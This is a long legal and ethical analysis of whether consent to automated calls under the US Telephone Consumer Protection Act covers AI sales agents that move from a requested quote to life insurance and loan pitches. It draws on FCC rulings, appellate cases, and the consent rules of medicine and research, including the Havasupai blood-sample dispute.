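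A company that plays a recording can check the script before dialling to work out which consent it needs, but it may not know this in advance if it uses an AI agent. Suppose an insurer has only oral consent to call a customer about a late payment, and during the call the agent hears a baby and mentions life insurance. The call now includes an advertisement, so under the FCC's rule it seems to have needed written consent from the start. Maria's insurer avoids this particular problem because her consent box mentions marketing.

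### The rule that calls stay on topic

In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that would have directly addressed a case like Maria's loan. According to the National Law Review, the FCC wanted to close what it called the "marketing partner" gap, in which one ticked box let many callers, often unrelated, call the same person. The FCC had recently taken action against Urth Access, a company that made robocalls about student loans after seeking consent for calls on unrelated topics. A separate website listed more than 5,000 potential callers.

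Under the new rule, a consumer could consent to marketing robocalls from only one seller at a time, and the calls had to be "logically and topically associated" with the interaction that prompted the consent. For example, the FCC said that someone who gives consent on a website for comparing car loans has not agreed to calls about loan consolidation. The FCC declined to define the phrase further, predicting that cautious callers would keep to what consumers would clearly expect.

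The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a group of more than twenty insurance-related businesses, challenged the rule. Its members included lead generators, which collect shoppers' details and sell them to companies that want to call. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down the rule on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect.

Because Congress left "prior express consent" undefined, the court inferred in Branch's opinion that Congress had adopted the ordinary common-law idea of consent. Under that idea, consent is express when someone "clearly and unmistakably" states it. A person looking for a car loan could clearly consent to calls about loan consolidation by ticking a second box that says she would like them too, but the FCC's rule would have disregarded her consent because of the website it appeared on. The court concluded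 that the FCC was changing the Act when it had power only to implement it.

At the hearing, the FCC's own lawyer gave answers that supported this conclusion. The judges asked about a consumer who ticks boxes for three mortgage companies and a fourth for a home repair business. The lawyer agreed that the rule would cancel the fourth consent, and "absolutely" agreed that the Act without the rule would allow it. The FCC also argued that nobody can presume that consumers willingly invite calls from businesses unconnected to the website they are visiting. The court replied that a presumption about consumers in general doesn't settle what a particular consumer agreed to.

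The FCC's rule would indeed have stopped some people from consenting to calls they wanted. But the consumers in the court's examples named the subject, and Maria's box never mentioned loans. The decision removes an automatic ban on the loan pitch and leaves a court to decide, on the facts, whether agreeing to "marketing calls" on a car insurance page is a clear and unmistakable request to hear about loans.

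The company has a stronger argument about who may call. Branch relied on an earlier case in which hotels had agreed to receive faxed advertisements from a franchise company's "affiliates". The court in that case held that the hotels had given the affiliates permission, even though the agreement described the affiliates only vaguely. "Partners" is hardly vaguer than "affiliates", but a hotel presumably reads a franchise agreement more carefully than Maria read her form.

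### After the courts stopped deferring

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the Hobbs Act does not oblige trial courts to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. They must interpret the TCPA for themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". A judge hearing a case like Kolinek's would no longer have to start from the FCC's orders.

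In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX*, the Fifth Circuit rejected the written-consent rule for telemarketing calls (Elrod, 2026). Radley Bradford had a contract with a Texas pest-control company and had given it his mobile number in case it "needed to get in contact". The company sent him prerecorded calls to schedule inspections before renewing his plan. He argued that these were telemarketing and required written consent. The court held that oral consent was enough whether or not the calls were telemarketing, because nothing in the Act treats marketing calls differently. It relied on a legal dictionary from around the time of the Act, which defined express consent as consent given by word of mouth or in writing. The FCC's regulation still exists, but courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi must follow the Fifth Circuit.

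*Bradford* also addresses the scope of consent. Bradford had apparently expected only appointment reminders. The court said that he "did not so limit the calls" when he gave his number, and that he never objected to them. He had also renewed his plan four times, which the court said supported the view that his consent included calls of this type. On the intention account of consent, his private expectation would have mattered a great deal, but the court gave it almost no weight against what he had said and done.

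In *Van Patten*, the reason for giving a number limits the consent even if the consumer never mentions a limit. *Bradford* puts more of the burden on the consumer to state one. The two courts might well have agreed about Bradford himself, since the calls were about the plan he had given his number for. They could easily disagree about Maria, who also stated no limit. The Ninth Circuit built the *Van Patten* test largely from FCC orders, and after *McLaughlin* another court could decline to follow it. But courts may still apply the test without the FCC's support, because consent at common law also covers only certain conduct.

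### Proving that anyone ticked the box

So far we have assumed that the person really gave the number or ticked the box, but David Van Elzen denied doing so. American Home Shield, a home warranty company, sent him four text messages although his number was on the national do-not-call list. The company said someone had filled in a form on its website with his name and number. The form had a notice above the button that clicking it meant consenting to prerecorded messages, automated calls and texts.

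Van Elzen replied that he was a renter with no use for a home warranty, and that the email address on the form misspelled his name. The company answered that he had brought twelve similar suits. Its forensic expert found that, five days before the form arrived, someone using his laptop had visited a home improvement quote website that listed American Home Shield as a partner. Someone had also deleted browsing records around the day he took the laptop to a computer technician, shortly before he sued. But the expert found no trace of a visit to American Home Shield's own site.

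The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin agreed with *Bradford* that the Act does not require written consent, and held that clicking "submit" below such wording is express consent. But it could not decide without a trial whether Van Elzen was the person who clicked. The company's evidence was strong, yet he had sworn that he never sent the form, and a jury could have believed him. The company won instead because it had careful procedures for avoiding calls to people on the do-not-call list. That defence belongs to the do-not-call part of the Act, so it would not obviously protect a company that Maria sued for using an artificial voice.

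A company can use a log to prove that it received a form, but it is harder to prove who sent the form or whether that person read it. Even a perfect log wouldn't settle whether clicking binds someone to terms she never read.

In an earlier case, *Johansen v. Efinancial*, the phone call helped to prove consent. An insurance company said Johansen had requested a life insurance quote online, and he denied it. The court noted that he stayed on the phone for 26 minutes, expressed interest in $50,000 of cover and answered detailed questions about his health and criminal record before he objected. It decided for the company without a trial.

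The company could use the same reasoning against Maria by citing a recording in which she answers the agent's questions about her debts. But because the Act requires prior consent, her answers are at most evidence of what she had agreed to *before* the call. They would be poor evidence if the agent got them by changing subjects so smoothly that she never noticed a good moment to object.

### Taking consent back

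The Act doesn't expressly provide for revoking consent, but courts have allowed it, mainly because people can withdraw consent at common law. Van Patten argued that he had revoked his consent by cancelling his membership. The court held that ending a contract isn't enough, and that a consumer has to clearly express that he doesn't want calls or texts. Van Patten could have said so when he cancelled, or replied "STOP" to the first text.

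From 2015 the FCC let people revoke consent in any reasonable way, including by telling the caller. In 2024 it added a rule that opting out of one kind of automated call would stop every kind that needed consent. It kept postponing that part of the rule, most recently until 31 January 2027. Banks and consumer groups objected that someone who opted out of payment reminders might stop getting fraud alerts without realising it.

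The FCC replaced the postponed rule with an order released on 1 October 2026. The order took effect on 25 November and makes two main changes to the rules on revoking consent, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). When someone opts out of an informational call, the company may now treat the request as covering only that category of call. A company may also name one exclusive way to opt out and ignore requests made in any other way, if it clearly discloses the method in the call or text. The method can be an automated voice or keypress system, a text reply using set words such as "stop", or a website or phone number.

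The first change does not apply to marketing. Someone who opts out of a marketing call revokes her consent to *all* future marketing robocalls from that caller. This protects people who want no more sales calls, but it gives Maria no way to limit her consent to calls about car insurance.

The second change makes more sense for recordings than for agents. A draft of the order, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), explains that companies found it slow and expensive to process requests phrased in many different ways, often by hand. Some businesses also complained that people planning to sue avoided the simple opt-out and used ambiguous phrases that automated systems would miss. But an AI agent can understand a request like "please don't ring me again" in almost any wording. Under the new rule, a company whose agent understood Maria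 might still argue that she had not revoked her consent, because she was supposed to press 2.

Other rules limit that argument. According to the draft, a marketing call with an artificial voice must still offer an automated voice or keypress opt-out during the call, so the company couldn't just send Maria to a website. Separate do-not-call rules require telemarketers to honor home subscribers' requests not to be called, and to apply those requests to affiliates the customer would reasonably expect to be included. Even so, callers generally have up to ten business days to act on a request. The FCC is asking for comments on whether to shorten that period and how revocation should apply to affiliates.

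### Maria's call under these rules

The car insurance quote is the easy part of the call to defend. Maria asked for the quote, the page where she gave her number was about it, and she ticked a box accepting marketing calls by artificial voice. If she did tick the box, the insurer has a good case under every test above.

Whether Maria's consent covers the life insurance pitch is less certain. Under *Van Patten*, she could argue that she gave her number for car insurance, as the woman in *Jacksen* gave hers for servicing one car. But neither of those plaintiffs had ticked a box accepting marketing calls in general, and under *Bradford* Maria's failure to set a limit would count against her. The company can also argue that the Act regulates the *making* of a call, and that it had permission to call her with the quote. Maria would then have to explain how a lawful call became unlawful halfway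 through. I expect the company to win this argument more often than not, at least if life insurance is one of its own products.

The TCPA does not require the company to get permission for its questions about income and debts, even though they are the most intrusive part of the conversation. The questions are not advertisements, and the Act does not regulate what a caller may ask once the call is lawful. Other laws may restrict what the company does with her answers.

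Maria's best legal argument is about the loan, because both the subject and the business have changed. The FCC's abandoned rule would have settled this in her favour. Without it, the lender has to show that "marketing calls" from "partners" clearly and unmistakably included a loan offer from a company the form may not have named. Some courts would accept that, and others probably would not.

The company may therefore have legal permission to do more than it has moral permission to do. One reason is that Congress was mainly concerned with the intrusion of the call itself. It found that unrestricted telemarketing could be a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, and it let people waive their protection against being called. Under Manson and O'Neill's account of consent as a waiver, a person who waives that protection keeps all the others.

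Courts also answer a different question from whether Maria was wronged. The Eleventh Circuit held that the FCC lacked the power to ban calls about unrelated products in this way, remarking that "atextual good policy cannot overcome clear text". It did not find that such calls were harmless or that customers expected them. A company can cite the decision to show that one particular rule doesn't bind it, but the decision doesn't explain why the company thought a customer wanted a loan.

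The FCC's argument about presumption failed in court, but it is much stronger as a moral argument. The court could dismiss it because some customers on a car website do want to hear about loans, and a categorical rule would override their wishes. But on Dougherty's evidence account, the scope of Maria's consent depends on what the insurer may reasonably presume about her.

The law can also be stricter than morality. If Maria had told the insurer over the phone that she wanted an automated call about loans, it does not seem that the call would have wronged her, but the FCC's written-consent rule would still have forbidden it, at least outside the states where *Bradford* is binding.

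## Does consent to recorded or artificial voices cover a conversing AI?

The words "artificial or prerecorded voice" beside Maria's box come from the TCPA, which was passed decades before any machine could hold a sales conversation. Whether her tick covers the agent depends first on whether an AI's voice is legally "artificial", and then on whether agreeing to hear such a voice includes agreeing to talk with it.

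### The 2024 ruling

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice suggested they skip the state's presidential primary. On 8 February the FCC released a ruling that the TCPA's restrictions on artificial voices "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices", according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A company therefore needs consent before it calls someone with an AI voice, and written consent if it is selling something. This applies even if an employee on the line controls the voice and appears to be the one speaking.

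The ruling protects people who never gave consent, but it also helps companies that already have it. If an AI voice is a kind of artificial voice, a customer who agreed to artificial voices has arguably agreed to AI ones. The FCC also presented the ruling as a reading of existing law. Commissioner Gomez (2024) says in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that the agency "confirms" what the Act prohibits. On that view, AI voices already counted as artificial voices when people ticked consent boxes ten years ago.

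To sue over the agent's voice, Maria has to argue that it is artificial, but the company can agree with her and point to the box. Judges have been free to reject the FCC's ruling since *McLaughlin*, but persuading one to do so wouldn't help her much, because if the agent's voice were not artificial, the company might not have needed her consent at all, unless it used an autodialler.

Her better reply is that the same phrase can cover different things in a statute and on a form. A statutory prohibition can apply to inventions nobody had thought of when Congress passed it, but consent is limited by what the person meant, communicated or gave evidence of meaning, depending on which account of scope we accept. The ruling is also about how a machine produces a voice. A customer who accepts the voice hasn't necessarily accepted a system that listens to her answers and uses them to choose its next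 question.

### What the FCC proposed

Six months later, the FCC proposed rules that would have required companies to mention AI explicitly. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), defines an AI-generated call as one in which "computational technology or other machine learning" processes natural language and produces the artificial voice or text that the called person receives. The definition applies whatever tool the caller uses, but only to outbound calls, meaning those the company places.

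This definition plainly covers Maria's agent, but it is so broad that it could also cover a dentist's reminder read aloud in a synthetic voice. The AAPC (2024), which represents political consultants, objected that it was too broad and would be expensive to comply with. The FCC asked whether the definition covered too much or too little, and whether it needed a definition at all when the Act already mentions artificial voices.

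Under the proposal, companies would have had to disclose their use of AI when the customer gave consent and again at the start of every call that used an AI-generated voice. For calls that need written consent, the agreement would have had to state clearly that the customer was specifically authorising calls with AI-generated content. Callers that use artificial voices already have to identify themselves at the start of a call, but they don't have to reveal what technology they are using. The FCC also asked whether a special tone or icon should mark AI calls, and whether customers should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same company.

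If these rules had been in force, Maria's consent box would have mentioned AI, and the agent would have told her it was an AI before giving her the quote. But both disclosures describe how the call is made, and neither would have told her that the agent might ask about her debts or try to sell her a loan. A customer who reads "AI-generated calls" could still imagine a recorded message in a synthetic voice, because the FCC's definition includes those.

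### Should old consents count?

Companies already held many consents to artificial or prerecorded voices. The FCC asked whether it should "grandfather" these consents, which means letting companies keep relying on them under the old rule after a new one takes effect. The exemption could last indefinitely or for a limited time.

The FCC considered this because it believed that many large businesses had collected consents in line with its rules over several decades and relied on them for a large volume of calls every day. If they had to ask everyone again, customers might stop receiving calls they wanted, and companies could face lawsuits over practices that had been legal. The FCC also saw that separate consents might confuse people who refused AI calls but then received one under an older permission. It asked whether announcing the AI at the start of each call would reduce the harm to people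 who had consented before the change.

These questions suggest that the FCC thought the old consents already covered AI voices. It referred to practices that were "currently compliant, but may not be going forward", and a business can keep relying on an old consent only if that consent applied in the first place. A court could give this some weight, though the FCC was asking about a possible rule and did not decide the point.

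The argument from reliance is much stronger for some calls than for others. A pharmacy that collected consents for recorded reminders in 2015 can fairly object to collecting them all again because a computer now generates the voice, since its customers still receive the kind of call they agreed to. But it wasn't relying on those consents for open-ended conversations, which it had no means of automating. If it now replaces the reminders with an agent that asks patients about their health and recommends products, it is using the old consents for something new. The FCC could have let the old consents cover only the reminders, but its definition put both kinds of call in the same category.

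### Consent for some AI calls only

Consumer groups made a distinction that the FCC's definition lacked, based on whether a person chose the words of the call. In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, written for the National Consumer Law Center and three other groups, Saunders and Carter (2024) opposed AI-specific consent for simple informational calls. They argued that when a person has decided the exact words of an appointment reminder, it makes no difference to the patient whether a human recorded them or an AI generated the voice, so ordinary consent to artificial or prerecorded voices should be enough.

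They wanted AI-specific consent, and a disclosure at the start of the call, for two other kinds of call. The first kind clones a particular person's voice or falsely claims to come from a business or government body. The second is interactive, meaning an AI-generated voice asks questions or gives the person information targeted at them. Maria's call becomes interactive once it gives her a personal quote, so under this rule the box she already ticked would not cover any of it.

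Saunders and Carter thought that, under existing law, consent to artificial voices was already not consent to interactive AI. They drew an analogy with two FCC statements. In 2012 the FCC said that someone who gives a number for service calls doesn't necessarily expect telemarketing, and in 2015 it said that a call must be "closely related" to the purpose for which the person gave the number. But both statements were about the purpose of a call, and an AI agent may call for exactly the purpose the customer had in mind. They therefore need a separate reason to think that conversation changes what she agreed to.

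They said people may not realise they are talking to a machine, which may also invent facts or treat some groups worse than others. A right to withdraw consent to AI calls is of little use to someone who can't tell which calls are from an AI. Their most relevant example is a debt collector's agent that asks questions to find out how much a person can pay and then presses for payment.

A disclosure at the start of the call would deal with the confusion and let people know when to withdraw consent. It would help much less with the debt collector, because a person can know that she is talking to an AI and still not see why it is asking about her rent. That example is therefore the best argument for asking permission in advance, but it concerns probing and pressure, which human debt collectors use too. The consumer groups' rule uses interactivity as a rough sign that a call may involve these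 tactics. The rule would cover many harmless conversations, such as one in which an agent reschedules a dental appointment, but a company could easily apply it before dialing.

Industry groups wanted no new rules, or narrow ones, according to Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024). CTIA, the wireless industry's association, thought special consents would confuse consumers and discourage useful technology. The American Bankers Association feared that customers who saw "AI-generated" would refuse consent and then miss alerts about suspicious activity on their accounts. NCTA, the cable industry's association, saw "nothing inherently harmful" in using AI to make calls.

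The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. The bankers' example is mostly about short notices, and the consumer groups didn't want new rules for those either. USTelecom, another industry group, agreed with the National Consumer Law Center that regulation should depend on how likely the AI is to harm or confuse the person called. The two sides still disagreed about whether an ordinary sales or service conversation is risky enough to need its own rule.

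### What became of the proposal

The FCC does not appear to have adopted any of this by December 2026. Its TCPA changes that took effect on 25 November concern opt-outs and fraud alerts, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. All five commissioners voted for the 2024 proposal, but one of them, Brendan Carr, who now chairs the agency, warned at the time that "there's a risk of overdoing it early on".

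The FCC would also find part of the proposal harder to defend now. Saunders and Carter argued that the FCC's power to implement the Act includes the power to define "prior express consent" as informed consent, so people would have to be told about interactive AI before they could consent to it. Two months later, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the rule requiring calls to stay on topic because the FCC had defined consent more narrowly than its ordinary legal meaning. A company could make the same objection to AI-specific consent. The disclosure at the start of each call may be easier to defend, because the Act separately requires the FCC to set technical and procedural standards for artificial-voice systems.

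Without a new rule, courts have to decide from the words and circumstances whether an old consent covers an agent. No court seems to have done so yet. The company calling Maria can cite the 2024 ruling and the plain words of the box. Maria can cite *Van Patten* on context and argue that a reasonable customer expects an artificial voice to deliver a message. The company probably has the stronger argument if its agent only reads out the quote and answers questions about it, since she asked for the quote and loses little by being able to reply. The more the agent uses her answers to probe and sell, the less the call resembles what the form describes.

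### When the customer rings, or the agent texts

These consent rules apply only when a company makes the call. According to the FCC's proposal, the Act's restrictions on artificial voices don't cover technology that answers inbound calls. If Maria had rung the insurer herself and an AI agent had answered, the company would not have needed her consent under this part of the Act, even if the agent had gone on to discuss life insurance and the loan. The agent that eHealth uses to prescreen people who ring its call centre also falls outside these rules.

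The distinction between making and receiving a call makes sense in a law about unwanted calls, since answering someone who dialed a number doesn't intrude on her. It is less useful for deciding what she has agreed to discuss. A customer who calls about her car has given no more sign of wanting a loan than one who receives a call about her car.

An agent that sends text messages can also avoid the artificial-voice rule. The Ninth Circuit counts a text as a "call", but it held in 2023 that a "voice" has to be audible, so a silent text from an AI agent doesn't use an artificial voice. An agent could have the same conversation with Maria by text, including the questions about her debts, even if she hadn't consented to an artificial voice. The company may still need consent if it sends the text with an autodialler, and the FCC's 2024 proposal would have required AI disclosures only for autodialled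 texts.

### What happens once a call has begun

Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard an unsolicited text urging him to vote, along with a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded automatically but would play only if he tapped it. Howard sued because the video contained a prerecorded voice. In the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), two of the three judges ruled against him.

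The majority read "make" in the Act's phrase "to make any call" as referring to how a call begins. The committee had begun this call with silent text, and Howard would hear the voice only if he chose to play the video. The judges thought Congress wanted to spare people the nuisance of answering the phone and hearing a machine. They compared the video to a call in which a live person asks whether the customer is willing to listen to a recording. They also pointed out that if the Act covered every recorded voice during a call, a business could play instrumental music for a customer on hold but not a song with vocals.

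Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect changed "make" to "begin" and so added a limit that Congress never wrote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, also criticized the decision in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026). According to Backman and Taub's *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (2026), the decision seems to be the first by a federal appeals court to draw this line so clearly. It binds federal trial courts only in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

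Howard's case involved neither an AI agent nor a change of subject, so any consequences for drift have to be inferred. One inference is that a company might avoid the artificial-voice rule by having a person begin the call. An employee could greet Maria, ask whether she minds speaking to an automated assistant, and hand her over to the agent. This closely resembles the majority's example of a live caller who offers to play a recording. It would also give her a real choice about whether to talk to an AI, but not about what the AI would discuss.

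The decision also strengthens the insurer's argument that the Act regulates how a call is made, not what the conversation later covers. Maria's call began with a kind of voice she had accepted and a quote she had asked for. If the artificial-voice provision applies only to the start of a call, nothing the agent says ten minutes later can make the call unlawful under it. The majority's account of the Act's purpose also supports this argument, because the phone doesn't ring again when the agent changes the subject.

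Maria could still reply that her insurer called her both to give her a quote and to sell her a loan, and that she agreed only to be called about the quote. *Howard* decides when a caller has used an artificial voice to make a call. Her insurer plainly did, so it needed her consent to that call, but *Howard* doesn't explain how to tell which call she consented to.

This argument depends on what the company planned. If the agent's instructions included the loan, the company arguably made the call partly to sell it. If the agent brought up loans without being instructed to, the company made the call to deliver the quote, and the Act may not apply to the part about loans. Companies would then be legally safer with agents they controlled less, which is hard to accept as a rule about consent. A judge could avoid this result by treating anything the agent could sell as part of the call's purpose,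 but *Howard* doesn't require that.

### Disputes over AI calls

Lawsuits over AI sales calls are at an early stage. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in a Texas federal court against a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates. The suit alleges that the firms, which bring claims for large numbers of people who blame the same product or event for their injuries, sought clients with AI-generated telemarketing calls that broke federal and Texas law. The case will not resolve what a ticked box like Maria's covers unless the firms can point to some earlier consent.

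On 31 August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The exemption would apply to all such callers, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Each caller could call a number up to three times in any 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out.

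The petition takes these conditions from the current rules for noncommercial recorded calls to residential landlines, which the FCC first exempted from the consent requirement in 1992. If an AI voice legally counts as an artificial voice, it seems a political group can already use an AI agent to canvass people on their landlines without consent. The exemption, which the FCC created when these calls were recordings, would now cover conversations too.

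David McIntosh, the president of Club for Growth, argued that the FCC should treat political speech as it already treats calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments. He said the Constitution protects talking to voters no less than it protects "a delivery update" (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). He may be right about the protection, but the comparison doesn't show that the two kinds of call intrude on people equally. A delivery update tells someone when a parcel will arrive, while a political group usually talks to voters to influence them.

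Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, opposed the petition, as did Common Cause and Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology. They feared a surge of unwanted or deceptive calls just before the November elections. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) objected on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center that the three-call limit would apply to each caller separately, so a voter could still hear from any number of campaigns and committees. Rouzer also warned that conversations with an AI could distort the facts and push people towards extremism, a danger that depends on what the agent says after the voter picks up.

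The FCC invited comments on 4 September and accepted replies until 19 October, according to its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the elections, and the FCC does not appear to have announced a decision since.

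## How do medicine and research handle consent to what cannot be specified in advance?

Doctors and medical researchers have dealt with consent to the unforeseen for much longer than telephone regulators have. A surgeon may discover a second problem while the patient is unconscious. A laboratory may keep a blood sample for decades and use it in studies that nobody had thought of when the donor signed. Surgeons and researchers have developed different answers, and both depend on conditions that Maria's call may not meet.

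### When the surgeon finds something else

Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a large polyp and probably some diseased bones, and she agreed to an operation. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time and found it worse than the right, with dead bone in the inner wall. A doctor she had asked to attend also examined it and agreed. Williams operated on the left ear instead. He did it skilfully, but Mohr said it had greatly impaired her hearing, and she sued him for assault and battery.

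A patient who agrees to an operation authorises it "to the extent of the consent given, but no further", Brown wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905). The skill and good faith of the surgeon, Williams, could reduce the damages but did not replace the missing consent. Another doctor was present and had raised no objection, but that did not help Williams either. At a second appeal in *Mohr v. Williams*, Lewis (1906) pointed out that this doctor was there only to guard against the effects of the anaesthetic and had no authority to speak for the patient.

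Brown made an exception for emergencies. If an accident victim is unconscious and needs prompt surgery, the law implies consent. Surgeons may also extend an operation if they find an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated. Williams could not clearly rely on this exception, because he had found the problem through a separate examination and the evidence did not prove that the ear needed immediate treatment.

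Half a century later, Barnhill (1956), in *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott*, gave surgeons much more freedom to go beyond what a patient had specifically consented to. Kennedy had agreed to have her appendix removed. During the operation, Parrott found cysts on her left ovary and punctured them because he thought they could become dangerous. The veins in her leg later became inflamed, and she argued that he had operated without authority.

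The North Carolina Supreme Court ruled against her. It held that consent to a major internal operation is general unless there is evidence that the patient limited it. The surgeon may then treat any abnormal condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgment requires it. This rule applies only while the patient cannot consent and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

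Barnhill attributed the change to the spread of anaesthesia. When surgeons operated in people's homes on patients who were awake, they could ask before going further, so the law required them to. A modern surgeon who wanted consent to go further would have to leave the patient unconscious on the table and look for a relative, or close the incision and operate again another day.

By this reasoning, Maria is like a patient before anaesthesia, because the agent can ask her before going further and waiting for her answer does her no harm. The extension rule also relies on the surgeon's loyalty. Barnhill quoted an earlier decision that treated the surgeon as the unconscious patient's representative, because the patient had chosen him and presumably trusted his judgment. Maria did not choose the agent to represent her, and its job is to sell her something.

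Current guidance for British doctors is stricter than *Kennedy*. Under the General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* (2020), doctors must not exceed the scope of a patient's consent except in an emergency, and even then they must seek consent from a patient who is conscious. The guidance recommends agreeing the scope beforehand if treatment will come in stages, if different professionals will provide parts of it, or if doctors may have a chance to do something further while the patient can't decide. An insurer could follow similar advice by listing on its form the subjects of a call and the businesses involved.

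But the GMC says that even after an advance discussion, doctors should review the decision immediately before treatment. This is particularly important if a colleague saw the patient first, significant time has passed or any aspect of the treatment has changed. By that standard, the agent should check with Maria again before it offers the loan.

None of this requires an agent to ask permission before every sentence. For a quick examination, the GMC lets doctors rely on non-verbal consent, as long as they explain what they are doing, make clear that the patient can say no, and watch for signs of confusion or unhappiness. A question about the age of Maria's car needs no more than that, but the loan does, because it is more like a second operation.

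### The Havasupai blood samples

A surgeon can wait for the patient to wake up and then ask for consent, but researchers may want to use stored samples years later, when the donors have moved away or died. So they often ask for broad permission at the start. The best-known dispute over such permission involved the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people based in the Grand Canyon.

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into a perceived epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the tribe probably wouldn't be interested but did not rule it out, and she soon applied for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe. The Arizona Court of Appeals gives this account in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), where it had to view the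 facts in the light most favourable to the tribe at that stage of the case.

Researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people between 1990 and 1992 to study diabetes. They soon concluded that genes did not explain the tribe's diabetes, but they and others kept using the samples. This work led to publications that included at least four doctoral dissertations, and some of it concerned schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration studies contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon. The tribe found out about the other research in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission.

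*Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling, 2011) reports that Havasupai donors believed they had given blood only to help find a link to diabetes. But the consent form allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Many of the people who signed it spoke English as a second language, and most had not finished high school.

Even basic facts about the form are disputed. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* quotes its wording but also says the researchers did not seek written consent from the tribe's members. The science writer Ricki Lewis read a one-page form that an ethics board had approved, and reported in PLOS's *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent* (2013) that it did not contain the word "schizophrenia". Lewis still thought the press had made Markow a scapegoat, and argued in a later article that the alleged wrongs "never happened". The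 Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* objected that Lewis appeared not to have quoted any member of the tribe. Markow has denied wrongdoing and says the participants signed consent forms covering medical disorders other than diabetes.

Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* holds that the form's wording would permit the additional studies. That is plausible for schizophrenia, which is ordinarily understood as a behavioural or medical disorder. It is much less plausible for migration, because research into where a people came from is not research into the causes of a disorder. The tribe made a similar distinction in its order banishing the university from its land. It complained of research "for purposes unrelated to diabetes or any other medical disorder", which suggests that the tribal council did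 not then regard every study beyond diabetes as a breach.

On Dougherty's account of scope, the evidence of what the donors agreed to includes what the researchers knew or should have found out, as well as the form's wording. The researchers knew that the project had begun with a request for help with diabetes, and Martin had warned Markow about the limits of the tribe's interest. This makes it hard to defend even the schizophrenia research by citing a phrase on the form. The researchers could have found out whether the donors agreed to it by talking to them for a few minutes.

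The Arizona appeal concerned only whether the plaintiffs had given proper notice of their claims, and the parties settled before a trial could decide what the consent covered. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and to return the samples. According to Sterling, it also promised to help with scholarships and with getting federal money for a clinic. The settlement could not restore the donors' trust, and one told Bommersbach, in *havasupai blood samples*, that she would no longer go to the village clinic where the researchers had taken her blood.

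### Five kinds of consent

Mello and Wolf (2010) observe in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement did not resolve what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for future, possibly unrelated studies. Bioethicists have proposed several models, which differ in how much the donor decides at the start and who decides about each new study. The right-hand column of the table shows what each might look like on Maria's form.

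| Kind of consent | What the donor agrees to | What Maria's form might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named study | A call about this car insurance quote |
| Tiered | The kinds of study she picks from a list | Separate boxes for car insurance, life insurance and loans |
| Broad | A described range of future studies, with limits and oversight | Calls about insurance only, under rules that an outside body checks |
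| Blanket | Any future use | Calls about anything the company likes |
| Dynamic | New uses as they arise, usually through a website | A call about the quote, with a question before any new subject |

A tiered form would probably have prevented most of the Havasupai dispute. If donors could have ticked "diabetes" and left "mental illness" and "ancestry" blank, the researchers would have known which uses the donors had allowed. But a list can include only the uses somebody has thought of, and people can skim a long list as easily as a long paragraph.

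Others would treat the donor's sample as a gift or a loan. Caplan and Moreno, in *Havasu 'Baaja informed consent*, suggest asking people for a gift to research instead of their informed consent. A gift is close to blanket consent, but it at least makes clear to donors that they are giving up control. Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* describes the idea of people lending their DNA for a particular study and getting it back afterwards. Lending works better for blood than for conversation, because Maria could ask the company to delete the recording but couldn't make its staff forget about her debts.

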